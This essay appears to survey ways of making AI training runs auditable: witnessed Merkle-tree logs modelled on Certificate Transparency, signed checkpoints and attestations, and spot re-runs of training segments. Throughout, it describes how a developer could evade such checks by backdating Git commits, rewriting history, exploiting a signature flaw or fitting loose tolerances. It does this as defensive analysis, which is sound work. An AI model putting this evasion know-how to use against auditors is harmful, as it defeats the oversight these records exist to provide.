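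In February 2017, during an outage at Amazon's storage service, the log run by the security company Venafi restored itself from an outdated backup. It then signed a wrong tree head and served it to nine monitors over about two minutes. Venafi maintained that it had lost no certificates. *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs* (Ayer, 2017) began a discussion in which Ben Laurie, one of the protocol's designers, opposed removing the log if Venafi could show that it now contained every certificate under the wrong head. He argued that this would satisfy the purpose of the system, "if not the letter". Ayer replied that any program that had received the wrong head would keep reporting misbehavior, and that signing inconsistent heads should always lead to removal. Ayer's rule has the practical advantage that nobody has to judge whether a mistake was honest, though it looks harsh on operators that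 make honest mistakes.

A Merkle tree doesn't protect records against loss. After a database failure in September 2022, *Yeti CT log database issue* (Rowley, 2022) described a DigiCert log as "totally dead" and probably beyond recovery.

### Present scale and design

Cloudflare counted more than 17 billion certificates in the logs by April 2025. Cloudflare Radar's *Certificate Transparency for Cloudflare 'Nimbus2026'* shows that one current log holds about 5.5 billion entries and grows by about 610,000 an hour. An inclusion proof in a log of that size takes at most 33 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

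The original design became expensive at this scale. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) explains why Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit certificate authority, abandoned it. Each of its logs was a database of 7 to 10 terabytes covering half a year, and the yearly cloud bill approached seven figures. The receipts also caused problems. An operator could issue one immediately and then had a set period, conventionally 24 hours, to add the certificate, but several important logs missed the deadline.

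Newer logs store the tree as *tiles*, plain files with up to 256 hashes or certificates each. A full tile never changes, so ordinary web storage can serve it without a database, and anyone can copy it. The operator adds each submitted certificate to the tree before returning a receipt, typically after a second or two. The receipt includes the entry's position. Chrome began accepting applications for such logs in April 2025, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, updated in September 2026, lists only this kind among the logs it runs.

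Chrome plans a further change for 2027 that makes logging part of issuing a certificate. At present an authority usually signs first and collects receipts afterwards. With Merkle Tree Certificates, it adds the certificate to its own log and signs a tree head, which may cover millions of certificates. The website then shows the browser an inclusion proof. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) states that an authority will be unable to issue a certificate without putting it in a public tree. Because the authority will run the log, Chrome will also require a signature from a mirror, a full copy of the log run by a different organization, according to DeBlasio's *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like* (2026).

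### A log for a training run

An AI developer could keep its own log in the same way. Valsorda, who proposed the tile-based design for certificate logs, notes that the party that produces the entries also runs the log in the newer general-purpose logs. As with a hash chain, outsiders would have to hold the tree heads.

The developer would add an entry whenever a record was created: the plan, an approval, a settings file, a new version of a grader, a checkpoint, the metrics for a step, a scored attempt, the start of an evaluation. Each entry would contain a hash of the record combined with a random number, plus plain labels such as the kind of record and the step. The developer would keep the record itself.

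The volume of log entries is manageable. The hashes would fill 21 megabytes if each of the 656,000 steps in Olmo 3's first training stage had one entry, and an inclusion proof would contain 20 hashes. Reinforcement learning could add many millions of attempts, but Cloudflare's log software can take in more than 500 entries a second, or 43 million a day. If the developer sent a tree head to its witnesses every hour, a 56-day run would produce 1,344 of them. Each witness would need to keep only the latest, though an archive of all of them would help to date individual records later.

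Random numbers keep the contents secret, but the tree head still shows the number of entries. A rival who watched the count could estimate how fast training was going and when it stopped. The developer could hide this by adding dummy entries to keep the rate constant, or by showing its tree heads only to witnesses bound by confidentiality.

The fixed count also helps an auditor sample reinforcement learning episodes from the log instead of from a list the developer supplies. Suppose the witnesses have signed a tree head that covers 10 million logged episodes. The auditor draws 100 numbers between 1 and 10 million and asks for those entries. For each one, the developer must hand over the full record, its random number and an inclusion proof of 24 hashes. The developer cannot substitute a cleaner episode, and if it has lost or withheld a record, the auditor knows exactly which one is missing.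 The sample cannot include episodes that the developer never logged.

### Who would reject an unlogged model

| Part | For website certificates | For a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Writes entries | Certificate authorities | The developer's staff and training software |
| Operates the log | Eight organizations on Chrome's list in October 2025 | The developer, with mirrors elsewhere |
| Compares tree heads | Monitors, browser makers and, in newer systems, witnesses | A regulator, auditors, universities or rival developers |
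| Rejects what is not in the log | Browsers | No obvious counterpart |
| Looks for false entries | Site owners | An auditor with access to the records, or the staff who wrote them |

Witnesses are the easiest role to fill, because the work takes few resources and exposes no secrets. Motivating organizations to do it may be harder. DeBlasio writes that few organizations have a reason to run certificate logs, so Chrome expects each certificate authority to run a mirror that the others can use. AI developers could likewise mirror one another's logs. A mirror would preserve the hashes if a developer lost its own copy, but not the checkpoints and episodes that were hashed.

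It is much harder to find an equivalent of the browser for AI training. Browsers can reject unlogged certificates, so even a dishonest authority has to log a false certificate for it to be useful to an attacker, but a model's weights work equally well whether or not anybody logged the training. A government buyer or a cloud company that hosts the weights could refuse any model whose final weights did not appear in a witnessed log, but it would need the weights file or a trustworthy hash of it. A customer who reaches the model through the developer's own service sees only its answers and cannot tell which weights produced them.

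Even a strict buyer could not force every relevant entry into the log. If the buyer's rule covered only the final weights, a developer could comply with a single entry on the last day. The rule would also have to cover the plan, graders and checkpoints, and require witnessed tree heads from the time of the run. The developer could still omit a second run, or a grader it used for a week.

Merkle Tree Certificates suggest placing the check earlier. The training software could refuse to load a grader until it had an inclusion proof for that grader's hash. An engineer who swapped graders in a hurry would then create a log entry automatically, which should prevent most accidental omissions. A determined developer could still remove the check, so it is a weaker barrier than the browser, which the certificate authority does not write.

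AI training logs have no close counterpart to the site owners who check Certificate Transparency logs. Site owners know which certificates they requested, can be harmed by a false one, and can read every entry. Few people outside an AI company know whether a grader read the reasoning trace, and outsiders can't learn this from hashed entries. An auditor can open selected entries but, unlike a site owner, has no independent knowledge of what they should contain.

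The developer's own staff do have that knowledge. Crosby and Wallach's design suits them because it lets clients store events in a log that somebody else runs and later demand proof that the events are still there. An engineer who filed an objection to a grader could receive the entry's position and an inclusion proof of about 640 bytes. If the company later produced a file of objections without that one, the engineer could prove that the objection had been in the log before the date of a witnessed tree head. The engineer would need the original text and its random number, which a confidentiality agreement might forbid anyone to take home, but a regulator or auditor could hold those copies instead.

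Finally, no other log would hold a training log's entries unless the developer arranged it. The web survived the loss of Yeti 2022 because the certificates in that log also had receipts from other logs, and site owners can replace certificates anyway. A developer can't repeat two months of training because a bit flipped in its log, but it could submit every entry to two logs under different operators from the start. It would also need a rule, agreed in advance, for what happens when a log breaks. Otherwise it could use a hardware error as an excuse to drop an embarrassing entry. If the rule followed the Izenpe precedent, conflicting tree heads would end the log whatever the explanation, even that one of them came from a test run. The developer would then open a new log with the last good tree head as its first entry, and only the developer could vouch for any record from the gap that no other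 log covered.

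## Signed checkpoints, code versions and configuration files

A witnessed log can establish which checkpoints, settings files and graders a developer recorded, and in what order, but not how they are related. If the log holds the hashes of forty settings files and a thousand checkpoints, someone still has to state which settings produced which checkpoint, and outsiders need to be able to show later who made that statement. Digital signatures let them do so. Software distributors have relied on signatures for decades, but a common format for signing AI models dates only from 2025.

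### Signing a model step by step

The format comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a software industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. A free program called model-signing puts it into practice. By default the program uses Sigstore, a set of public services for signing software, and Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how the two work together:

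1. *Hash each file.* A model is a folder that contains weights, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model. The program hashes every file separately.
2. *List the hashes in a manifest.* The manifest pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. *Get a certificate.* The signer logs in through a service such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a certificate that links a newly made key to that identity and expires after about ten minutes.
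4. *Sign the manifest.* The program signs with the new key and then throws the key away, so nobody can steal it later.
5. *Enter the signature in a public log.* Sigstore's append-only log, Rekor, is a Merkle tree like the certificate logs. It takes in the signature and the certificate and returns an inclusion proof.

The program saves the manifest, signature, certificate and proof in one small file and leaves the model unchanged. Hashing is the only step that takes much computation, and it can be split across many processors. One processor core hashing 1 gigabyte a second would need almost four hours for the 14-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model, but a thousand such cores would need 14 seconds.

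To check a model, a user tells the program whose signature to expect, because anyone with a Google account can produce a valid signature on the same files. The program verifies the signature, hashes the files again and compares the hashes with the manifest. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to accept only a signature from one IBM address, confirmed by IBM's login service.

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the program's manual, advises signers to watch the log for signatures in their own name. A company that does this can discover that an insider has signed a model on its behalf without permission.

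### Dating a signature

Anyone checking a signature has to know when it was made, because the signing certificate is valid for only ten minutes. The first version of Rekor took the time from its own clock and kept it outside the Merkle tree, which fixed the order of the entries but not their dates. Sigstore's *Timestamps* acknowledges that such a time can be changed without detection. With the second version, the signing program instead gets a signed time from a separate timestamping authority.

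The newer log also stores less. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* tells users to keep inclusion proofs and longer signed statements themselves. Sigstore periodically starts a new log and closes the old one to new entries. An AI developer therefore needs its own archive if it may have to answer questions about a run years later.

Separate timestamps did not prevent a serious flaw, which Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* disclosed on 3 December 2026. It involved Ed25519, a common signature scheme in which a signature consists of a point *R* on a curve and a number *s*. A checker accepts the signature if

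*sB* = *R* + *kA*

where *A* is the signer's public key, *B* is a fixed point, and *k* is a number computed from *R*, *A* and the message. Sigstore accepted as a public key the curve's identity point, which acts like zero in addition. With that key, *kA* is zero whatever the message, so a single signature fits every possible file. The timestamp covers the signature and not the file, so a timestamp obtained during the ten valid minutes would fit every later file as well.

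Chainguard, a software security company, reported a flaw in Sigstore that would let an attacker who stole one login token sign new files indefinitely. Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day, 22 November. For training records, the developer would be a bigger worry than a thief. A developer could have used the flaw to create a signing key under its own name in March, then used that key in June to sign a rewritten record with a March timestamp. The log would still have offered some protection, because the rewritten record would either have been missing from it or have appeared among the June entries.

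### Who signs models now

NVIDIA is the largest known user. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. It signs with its own key, and its instructions for checking a model rely on the company's certificate rather than a public log. IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, though it still labels the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that automatically signs each model at upload with the uploader's identity.

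Signing models is more common than checking their signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that organizations running models still have to set up the check manually when they download one, although Red Hat now ships a component that can do it before a model starts.

In all these cases, the signed model is for other people to download. The same program could sign checkpoints during a run. Sigstore suggests building signing into the command that saves a model, so that it would happen automatically.

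NVIDIA signs models just before publication, after training, optimization and packaging. If an insider altered the weights before then, NVIDIA would unknowingly sign the altered version. For this reason, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends signing as close to creation as possible. It also recommends signing again at publication.

### Linking a checkpoint to its inputs

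A signed manifest identifies a model's files and the party that vouches for them, but not where the files came from. An attestation adds this information in a signed statement that a given step with given inputs produced a given output. Software distributors already use attestations widely. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes a common type that records the code repository, the exact version of the code and the automated workflow that built a package.

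For a training run, a developer could issue one attestation for each stage. The example below uses invented four-character hashes.

| Stage | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Raw text 11c0, filtering code 8d2e | Dataset 6fa1 |
| Pretraining | Dataset 6fa1, training code 93b4, settings 40b9 | Checkpoint c5d7 |
| Reinforcement learning | Checkpoint c5d7, grader d016, settings 77e3 | Checkpoint e208 |

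An auditor who starts with the released weights computes their hash, e208, and finds the attestation that lists it as the output. That attestation leads to checkpoint c5d7 and from there to dataset 6fa1. The auditor can then ask for the file behind any hash in the table. Suppose grader d016 reads the model's reasoning trace, but the developer later hands over a cleaned-up version that doesn't. The new file has a different hash, so the auditor will know it is not the grader in the attestation.

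Stages can be linked only if each one uses the same hash for a file as the stage before it. Keeping file formats constant is easier within one company than across several, but even there a team may convert a checkpoint to another layout between stages, and the conversion then needs its own attestation. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) identifies such links between stages as needing further research.

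Outsiders' trust in the chain also depends on who signs it. If the developer's own staff write and sign the attestations, outsiders are still relying on the developer's word. Two research systems assign the writing and signing to something that the person running the training does not fully control.

### Atlas: trusted hardware signs

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) of Intel Labs built *Atlas* for cases where a cloud company, a model-sharing site or the model's own producer may be dishonest. Atlas runs the training job inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. The prototype uses Intel's version, TDX.

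In hardware attestation, the processor hashes the software loaded when the protected area starts and signs the result with a key that traces back to Intel. An outsider can compare this hash with that of the program that should have been running. A small program alongside the training job hashes every input and output and monitors the settings and weights for changes. At the end of each stage, it signs the whole record with a key made inside the protected area. The record includes the hashes of the inputs' attestations, so the attestations form a chain like the one in the table. A modified version of Rekor checks the signatures before storing the record.

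Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas while fine-tuning BERT, whose original versions have 110 million and 340 million weights, and a model for ranking search results, built on base models of about 2 billion weights. Atlas slowed training by less than 8% in every test, although they call these tests preliminary. The 8% figure is a poor guide to the slowdown in frontier training. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model has about 800 times as many weights as the ranking model's base models, and frontier training takes place almost entirely on GPUs spread over many machines. The researchers still listed attestation of GPUs as a difficulty and attestation across several machines as future work.

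Atlas also assumes that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities and that nobody attacks it physically. These assumptions are reasonable for a customer who rents machines from a large cloud company. They are much less safe when a developer trains in its own data center and has physical access to the machines and a motive to falsify the record.

### AIBoMGen: the training platform signs

At Ghent University, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) designed *AIBoMGen*, a training service that acts as a neutral observer and needs no special hardware. A customer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The service trains the model in a locked-down environment, hashes the inputs and outputs, and issues a signed list of everything that went into the model. The service's name refers to a bill of materials, the parts list that manufacturers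 keep for a product. The platform signs the records for all jobs with a single key that it holds.

Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds regardless of the job's length, which was 3% of the shortest job (13 seconds) and less than 0.2% of the longest (nearly four minutes). The jobs were small and ran in TensorFlow, an older machine-learning framework, on a single consumer graphics card. Larger files would take longer to hash, but probably not enough to matter, since hashing is easy to divide among machines.

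The main drawback is that customers cannot run their own code, because it might interfere with the record. The prototype supports only approved procedures for classification and predicting numbers. A frontier developer writes its own training software and changes it constantly, so it could hardly work within these limits.

| | Atlas | AIBoMGen |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | A key made inside the trusted hardware | The platform, with one key for all jobs |
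| What outsiders must trust | Intel's hardware, the log and the checking service | The platform's operator and software |
| Measured overhead | Under 8% of training time | About 0.4 seconds per job |
| Tested on | Fine-tuning of BERT and of rankers with about 2 billion weights | TensorFlow jobs of up to four minutes |
| Main obstacle for frontier training | GPUs and runs on many machines | No custom training code |

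Both designs also depend on who runs them. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. A developer that ran AIBoMGen on its own servers would hold the signing key and could sign anything. Atlas makes the key harder to steal, but the outside parties that run the log and check the attestations still have to be honest.

Neither system checks whether the data is sound. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that a poisoned dataset in the correct format would pass their checks. The record would correctly identify the dataset, but someone would still have to examine the data to find the poisoning.

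### What a Git commit fixes

Attestations that identify a version of the code usually do so by its Git commit hash. Git is the program most software developers use to store successive versions of their files, and each stored version is called a commit. A commit's hash covers the contents of every tracked file, the author's name, a date, a message, and the hash of the previous commit. A Git history is therefore a hash chain. Once a developer has deposited a commit hash with an outsider, it cannot change the tracked code in that commit, or the history before it, without producing a different hash.

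Git's hash function is a minor weakness. Most repositories use SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Git now detects files made with that method, but a developer that wants its records to last should also hash the code with SHA-256.

A Git commit's date doesn't prove when the code was written. Git normally takes the time from the author's computer, and the author can replace it with any other. An engineer can write code in June and date the commit to March, and the hash will still be valid.

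Git also has standard commands for rewriting history, which engineers use to tidy their work before showing it to colleagues. An engineer can use the same commands to remove a commit that, for example, gave a grader access to the reasoning trace, and then rebuild everything after it. The later commits get new hashes, but the new history is as internally consistent as the old one. As with any hash chain, only someone who holds a hash or copy of the old history can show that it existed.

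A recorded commit hash can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. Engineers often edit a file and start a job without committing the change to Git. If the launch software then records the latest commit, the recorded version differs from the code that ran. To prevent this, the software can refuse to start a run while there are uncommitted changes, or save a copy of those changes with the run's settings.

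### Inputs that Git misses

Much of what affects a run is normally outside the repository. Training code calls libraries, compilers and drivers that other people maintain, and a new version of any of these can change the result even if the commit hash stays the same. Teams usually package this software in a container image. They should record the image's hash and not just its name, because someone can later move a name such as "training:latest" to a different image.

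*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) measured how much such details matter in quantization, which stores a finished model's weights in fewer bits so that it runs on ordinary computers. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded the full software environment that produced the files, partly because the file format has no field for it, and only 19 stated which release of the conversion program the publisher had used.

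Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate the files from four collections whose publishers had disclosed their inputs. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common format. After they supplied two missing details, seven of eight files matched bit for bit on one type of processor and five of eight on another. The details were the precision that the publisher had chosen for each part of the model and a compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third.

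The other files may still be reproducible, because a patient checker can try likely environments until one matches. But the result shows that small differences can break an exact match. Training has more inputs than quantization and far more arithmetic, so a training record that omits the environment probably won't allow an exact repeat. Liu and Tsai also could not exactly reproduce the publisher's file of calibration statistics. They conclude that publishers must keep the file itself and attach its hash to the output. The same applies to any intermediate file in a training run that nobody can regenerate exactly.

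The order of the training data needs similar care. Software usually shuffles the data with a random seed, but the seed gives the same order only with the same shuffling code, the same list of files and sometimes the same number of machines. A developer can avoid reconstructing these conditions by saving the order itself, or at least its hash.

A file name and version number are seldom enough to identify a grader. When the grader is a language model, its behavior depends on its weights, its instructions, its own random settings, and the code that assembles the text it reads. That code matters most for the kind of error that Anthropic and OpenAI reported, because their rule was about what the grader could see, and a checker could not have tested it from the grader's instructions alone. Staff may also keep the instructions in a database where they can edit them without a commit, so each version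 of the instructions needs its own hash and a record of the episodes it was used to score.

Finally, settings change during a run. Long runs are often interrupted, and staff can change settings such as the learning rate or the mix of data at each restart. A settings file from the first day may therefore describe only the first few hours. OLMo-core can save settings files with its checkpoints, which show when most changes happened to within one checkpoint interval. A better record would have an entry for each restart with the new settings, who approved them and why.

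### Two projects that record their runs in public

Marin's contributors post a plan and a predicted result before each full run, which shows what a developer can publish in advance. They post these in Marin's tracker on GitHub, which dates each post with its own clock, so contributors cannot backdate a plan the way they can backdate a Git commit. GitHub also keeps earlier versions of an edited post, although people with the right permissions can delete the contents of those versions.

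A training run can legitimately depart from a plan posted in advance. Outsiders therefore can't treat the plan as a description of the finished run, and later changes need their own dated records. Marin, for example, started training its first model with 8 billion weights before it had settled on a full recipe, and changed the data mix and the learning rate along the way. It later published an account of these phases, together with the code and the trained model.

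Olmo 3 shows how much a developer can release after training. The Allen Institute for AI published its training records along with its paper, and anyone with a copy has since been able to detect changes to them. The release alone can't show that nobody edited a log in the months before publication, though there is no reason to suspect that anyone did.

An outsider without a large budget can use these materials to search the released data for a particular document, test how an ability develops from one checkpoint to the next, or read the graders' code. Some steps take little compute to repeat. For example, the Olmo team merged the results of two parallel runs, and anyone with both sets of weights can do the same arithmetic and compare the result with the published model.

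Repeating a whole training run to check it can be expensive. Training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 1.38 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $2.75 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A checker could instead repeat a short stretch between two checkpoints, if the optimizer's state is available as well as the weights.

A frontier developer could combine the two approaches without revealing its methods, by depositing hashes of its plans in advance and keeping a set of files as complete as Olmo's for an auditor.

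### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key, or someone who could log in under a particular name, vouched for a file. A signature made with a stolen key or login looks the same. Nesbitt gives the example of a software registry that signs every package it receives, including one an attacker uploaded with a stolen login token.

A signature also makes a statement hard to disown. If a company signs an attestation that its model never trained on a certain dataset, it cannot later say the claim came from an unauthorized blog post or a misquoted employee. CoSAI's approach relies on this accountability. Users decide which signers to believe, and they trust a signer less if it turns out to have made a false claim. But somebody has to discover that the claim was false, which may never happen for a private training run.

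The signer may also be sincerely mistaken. Before Anthropic found that its reward code could read reasoning traces, its staff could have signed a statement that no grader had access to them. An attestation with the hash of the reward code would have been more useful, because an auditor could later have obtained that code and found the error. Attestations should therefore identify files wherever possible, not just summarize what staff believe about them.

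Google, which helped develop the model-signing program, states that the program's protection depends on the training infrastructure being trustworthy. If it is not, a developer could train a model on data it had promised to exclude, write an attestation that names a different dataset, and sign it with its genuine key. The weights and the named dataset would both match their hashes, and the log's inclusion proof would be correct. These checks do not test whether that dataset produced those weights, so an outsider would have to trust the developer's claim that it did.

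## Checking a training record by re-running parts of it

An outsider can repeat part of a training run to test whether a particular dataset produced a model's weights. Researchers have looked for ways to do this with a small fraction of the original compute.

### Repeating a few segments

The basic method comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which dealt with disputes over who had trained a model. A thief might have the finished weights, but only the real trainer should be able to show how training arrived at them. The trainer therefore keeps a log of the checkpoints, the data used between them, signatures of that data, and the settings. The training between two neighboring checkpoints is a segment, and a verifier checks the log one segment at a time:

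1. Choose a segment and load the checkpoint at its start.
2. Train on the logged data for the logged number of steps.
3. Measure the distance between the resulting weights and the checkpoint at the segment's end, treating each weight as one coordinate of a point.
4. Accept the segment if the distance is below a set tolerance.

Suppose a run takes 100,000 steps and the trainer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, which gives 1,000 segments. The verifier re-runs 20 of them, chosen at random, using 2% of the original training compute. If the trainer made up 100 of the segments, the verifier has an 88% chance of sampling at least one of them and catching the fabrication. That chance falls to 18% if the trainer made up only ten segments, and to 2% if the trainer made up one.

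The method therefore usually exposes a largely invented run but is likely to miss one brief alteration. It also takes fairly little compute for long runs. By checking 29 segments, the verifier would catch 95% of runs in which a tenth of the segments are false. The first training stage of Olmo 3 would have 2,624 segments at the software's default interval, so the verifier would re-run about 1.1% of that stage.

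The trainer has to commit to the whole log, for example by depositing a hash of it, before the verifier chooses which 20 segments to re-run. Otherwise the trainer could wait for the choice and do genuine training for only those segments.

### Rounding differences and the tolerance

The verifier needs a tolerance because two runs with the same code, data and random seed can end with different weights. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice therefore leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding their sum gives 16,777,218.

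A GPU divides a long sum among many parallel threads, and the order in which it combines their results can vary from one run to the next. Different GPU models also add in different orders. The resulting numerical differences are tiny after one step, but later steps build on them, and Shavit notes that two repetitions of the same training would gradually diverge. Restarting from a recorded checkpoint helps because the differences can grow over only one segment.

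A forger can exploit any remaining tolerance. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the comparison reduces millions of weights to one number, so several different checkpoints can fall below the threshold. The forger needs to reach only one of them. A tighter tolerance makes this harder but rejects more honest trainers whose hardware rounds differently.

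Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) report in *SciCheck* that researchers later constructed logs that pass the Proof-of-Learning check with less work than honest training requires. This was a serious failure, since the log was supposed to show that somebody had done the work.

### Replies in 2023 and 2024

Shavit's training transcript contains much the same material as a Proof-of-Learning log, but it has to withstand a stronger opponent. The thief in the 2021 paper lacks the real training history and wants to use less compute than the original training did, whereas an AI developer hiding a violation has the real history and might be willing to pay for the training twice. Shavit leaves a provably secure protocol as an open problem but suggests some safeguards. The developer would have to generate its starting weights from a public random number generator and a short seed, so that it couldn't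 present the last part of a long run as a complete short one. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, so that the developer would have to commit to its transcript without knowing them.

Shavit also proposes a way to protect confidentiality. The developer would at first hand over only hashes of the transcript, and later load the real files onto a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connections. The cluster would re-run the chosen segments and report only whether the files matched their hashes and passed the tests.

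Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, turned part of this into a working method called Proof-of-Training-Data. It takes away the trainer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. Both come from a seed *s*, which the trainer calculates from the data itself:

*s* = H( H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*d*ₐ), *r* )

Here H is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the items in the dataset, and *r* is a short random number that lets the trainer run several experiments on the same data. Changing one letter in one document produces an unrelated seed, and therefore an unrelated data order. A forger who wants a different dataset to fit the same checkpoints can do no better than guess.

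The second part of the method checks every segment without retraining. Language models briefly remember text they have just trained on, and the verifier can measure this as

M = (average error on text kept out of training) − (error on the text being tested)

In genuine training, M for a given piece of text is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model saw it, a pattern that invented checkpoints don't show. Testing 1% of the data in each segment takes about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, and the verifier can then re-run only the segments that look suspicious.

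Choi and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. The method exposed transcripts that joined two separate runs, and it could tell complete segments from ones where the trainer had secretly skipped even a small part of the data. Memory tests don't reveal undeclared extra data, because the verifier doesn't know what text to test. Adding 50% more data to a segment did move the weights suspiciously far, but a small addition would not. Choi and colleagues therefore say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors (behavior that appears only on a secret trigger).

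*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) aims to remove the need for a tolerance by controlling hardware differences. If a re-run segment matches the original bit for bit, the verifier can compare their hashes.

Making a training run exactly repeatable slows it down. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, measured the slowdown while training a model of 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. Forcing every calculation into a fixed order made training steps 1.6% slower with texts of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% slower with texts of 8,192 tokens. The slowdown may be greater for larger models, which often split each layer across several GPUs. The standard settings that make this arrangement repeatable cut communication speed between those GPUs by 64% to 89%, though a purpose-built program might avoid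 most of the loss.

Hardware faults also complicate checking. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, would contain between 100 and 1,000 silent errors, in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting it. An exact check would flag any of these errors in the parts it sampled, and a single mismatch would be as ambiguous as the flipped bit in the Yeti 2022 log.

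### Checking steps while the run is under way

Earlier methods require the trainer to store many large checkpoints until a verifier asks for them. The Training Witnesses system of September 2026 avoids this by repeating steps during the run, while the necessary data is still in memory. At each step, it adds to its hash chain in a fixed order:

1. The system records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer's state and the batch of data.
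2. The trainer's program carries out the update, and the system records fingerprints of the result.
3. The system hashes these entries to produce a random number, which selects about 1% of steps for checking.
4. If it selects this step, the system repeats the update from the saved state and compares the results.

The trainer learns whether a step will be checked only after committing to the step's result. Before the first step, it must commit to the starting weights, the optimizer's state and the compiled program that performs each update. Liu and Sharma limit the size of this program because a trainer could otherwise hide undeclared training data in the code.

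Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the system first multiplies each weight matrix by a much narrower random matrix and hashes the product. If the product keeps *l* numbers for each row, changing *l* or fewer weights in a row always changes the product. A forger might be able to change more weights without changing the product, so when the system repeats a step, it also compares one randomly chosen weight directly. This comparison is more likely to reveal a change that affects many weights.

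If each step has a 1% chance of being re-run, and re-running a false step always exposes it, the probability that *k* false steps all go undetected is 0.99ᵏ. This is 37% for 100 false steps and 5% for 300. A single false step goes undetected 99% of the time, so the trainer would have to re-run a larger share of steps, using more compute, to protect against a brief intervention.

Liu and Sharma trained models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights, using two GPUs for the largest. Memory use rose by at most 11%, in addition to the slowdown of up to 19%. They then replaced, added or removed training text, spreading the changes evenly over the run. The system repeated only 1% of steps and almost always detected changes of a size that earlier studies had found sufficient to poison a model. Liu and Sharma also tried to adjust a finished model so that it behaved differently on chosen text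 but kept its fingerprint. The fingerprint changed detectably in every attempt they report.

The outside verifier needs only the starting state, the final weights and the chain, and it can read the whole chain on one ordinary processor core. It can also check whether a passage was in the training data, because the chain contains a hash for every fixed-length stretch of text. A developer could use this to show that it had not trained on the questions of a public test, although the check would miss paraphrased questions, which would have different hashes.

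The main weakness is that the fast version relies on a disguised checking program running on the trainer's own machines. The formal proof relies on a cryptographic guarantee that the program ran correctly, and the fast version gives up that guarantee. Liu and Sharma did not get a full professional security audit, but they asked an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, to produce a false record, and it failed after eight hours. This is weak evidence of security, because a frontier developer could spend months on the problem with many stronger agents.

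The proof also treats an abandoned run as a failed one, so that a trainer can't keep restarting until the random checks miss its false steps. Frontier runs crash often, so a version for them would need a way to resume without giving the trainer a new set of random checks. The system also doesn't verify how the starting weights were produced, so a fine-tuning run could pass every check even if its starting model had been trained on forbidden data.

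### A posted plan and random re-runs

SciCheck, published in November 2026, is designed for scientists who check one another's work. Its designers assume that researchers need to experiment before they can fix their settings, so a researcher explores freely, then posts a blueprint of one planned run to a public append-only ledger. The blueprint specifies the dataset, model design, settings and procedure. The ledger keeps every blueprint with its verdict, so a researcher can't quietly drop a posted run that failed, but it doesn't show the earlier exploration.

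During the run, the researcher hashes the checkpoints from each epoch (one pass through the dataset) into a Merkle tree and posts the top hash. A random number that becomes available only after the hash is posted determines which segments to check. The researcher keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest, which reduces checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17.

The verifier first runs a statistical test, which compares measurements from each training step, such as the size of the weight changes, with those from its own run under the same blueprint. It then spot-checks the record by repeating ten segments of 50 steps each. The error for each segment is the distance between the repeated and recorded endpoints, divided by the distance the weights moved during the repeated segment. An error of 1 means the recorded endpoint is off by as much as the weights moved.

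Nguyen and colleagues trained 2,700 small models, with 100,000 to 500,000 weights, to classify physics data, tell cats from dogs, or reconstruct images of digits. Some of the simulated researchers tampered with the direction of the updates or corrupted the training data, and the full system caught all of them. Others trained for only part of the run and made up the rest. The spot-check's success against these depended on how much they had made up:

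| Share of the run made up | Predicted to pass ten checks | Passed in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | at most 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | at most 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | at most 0.1% | none |

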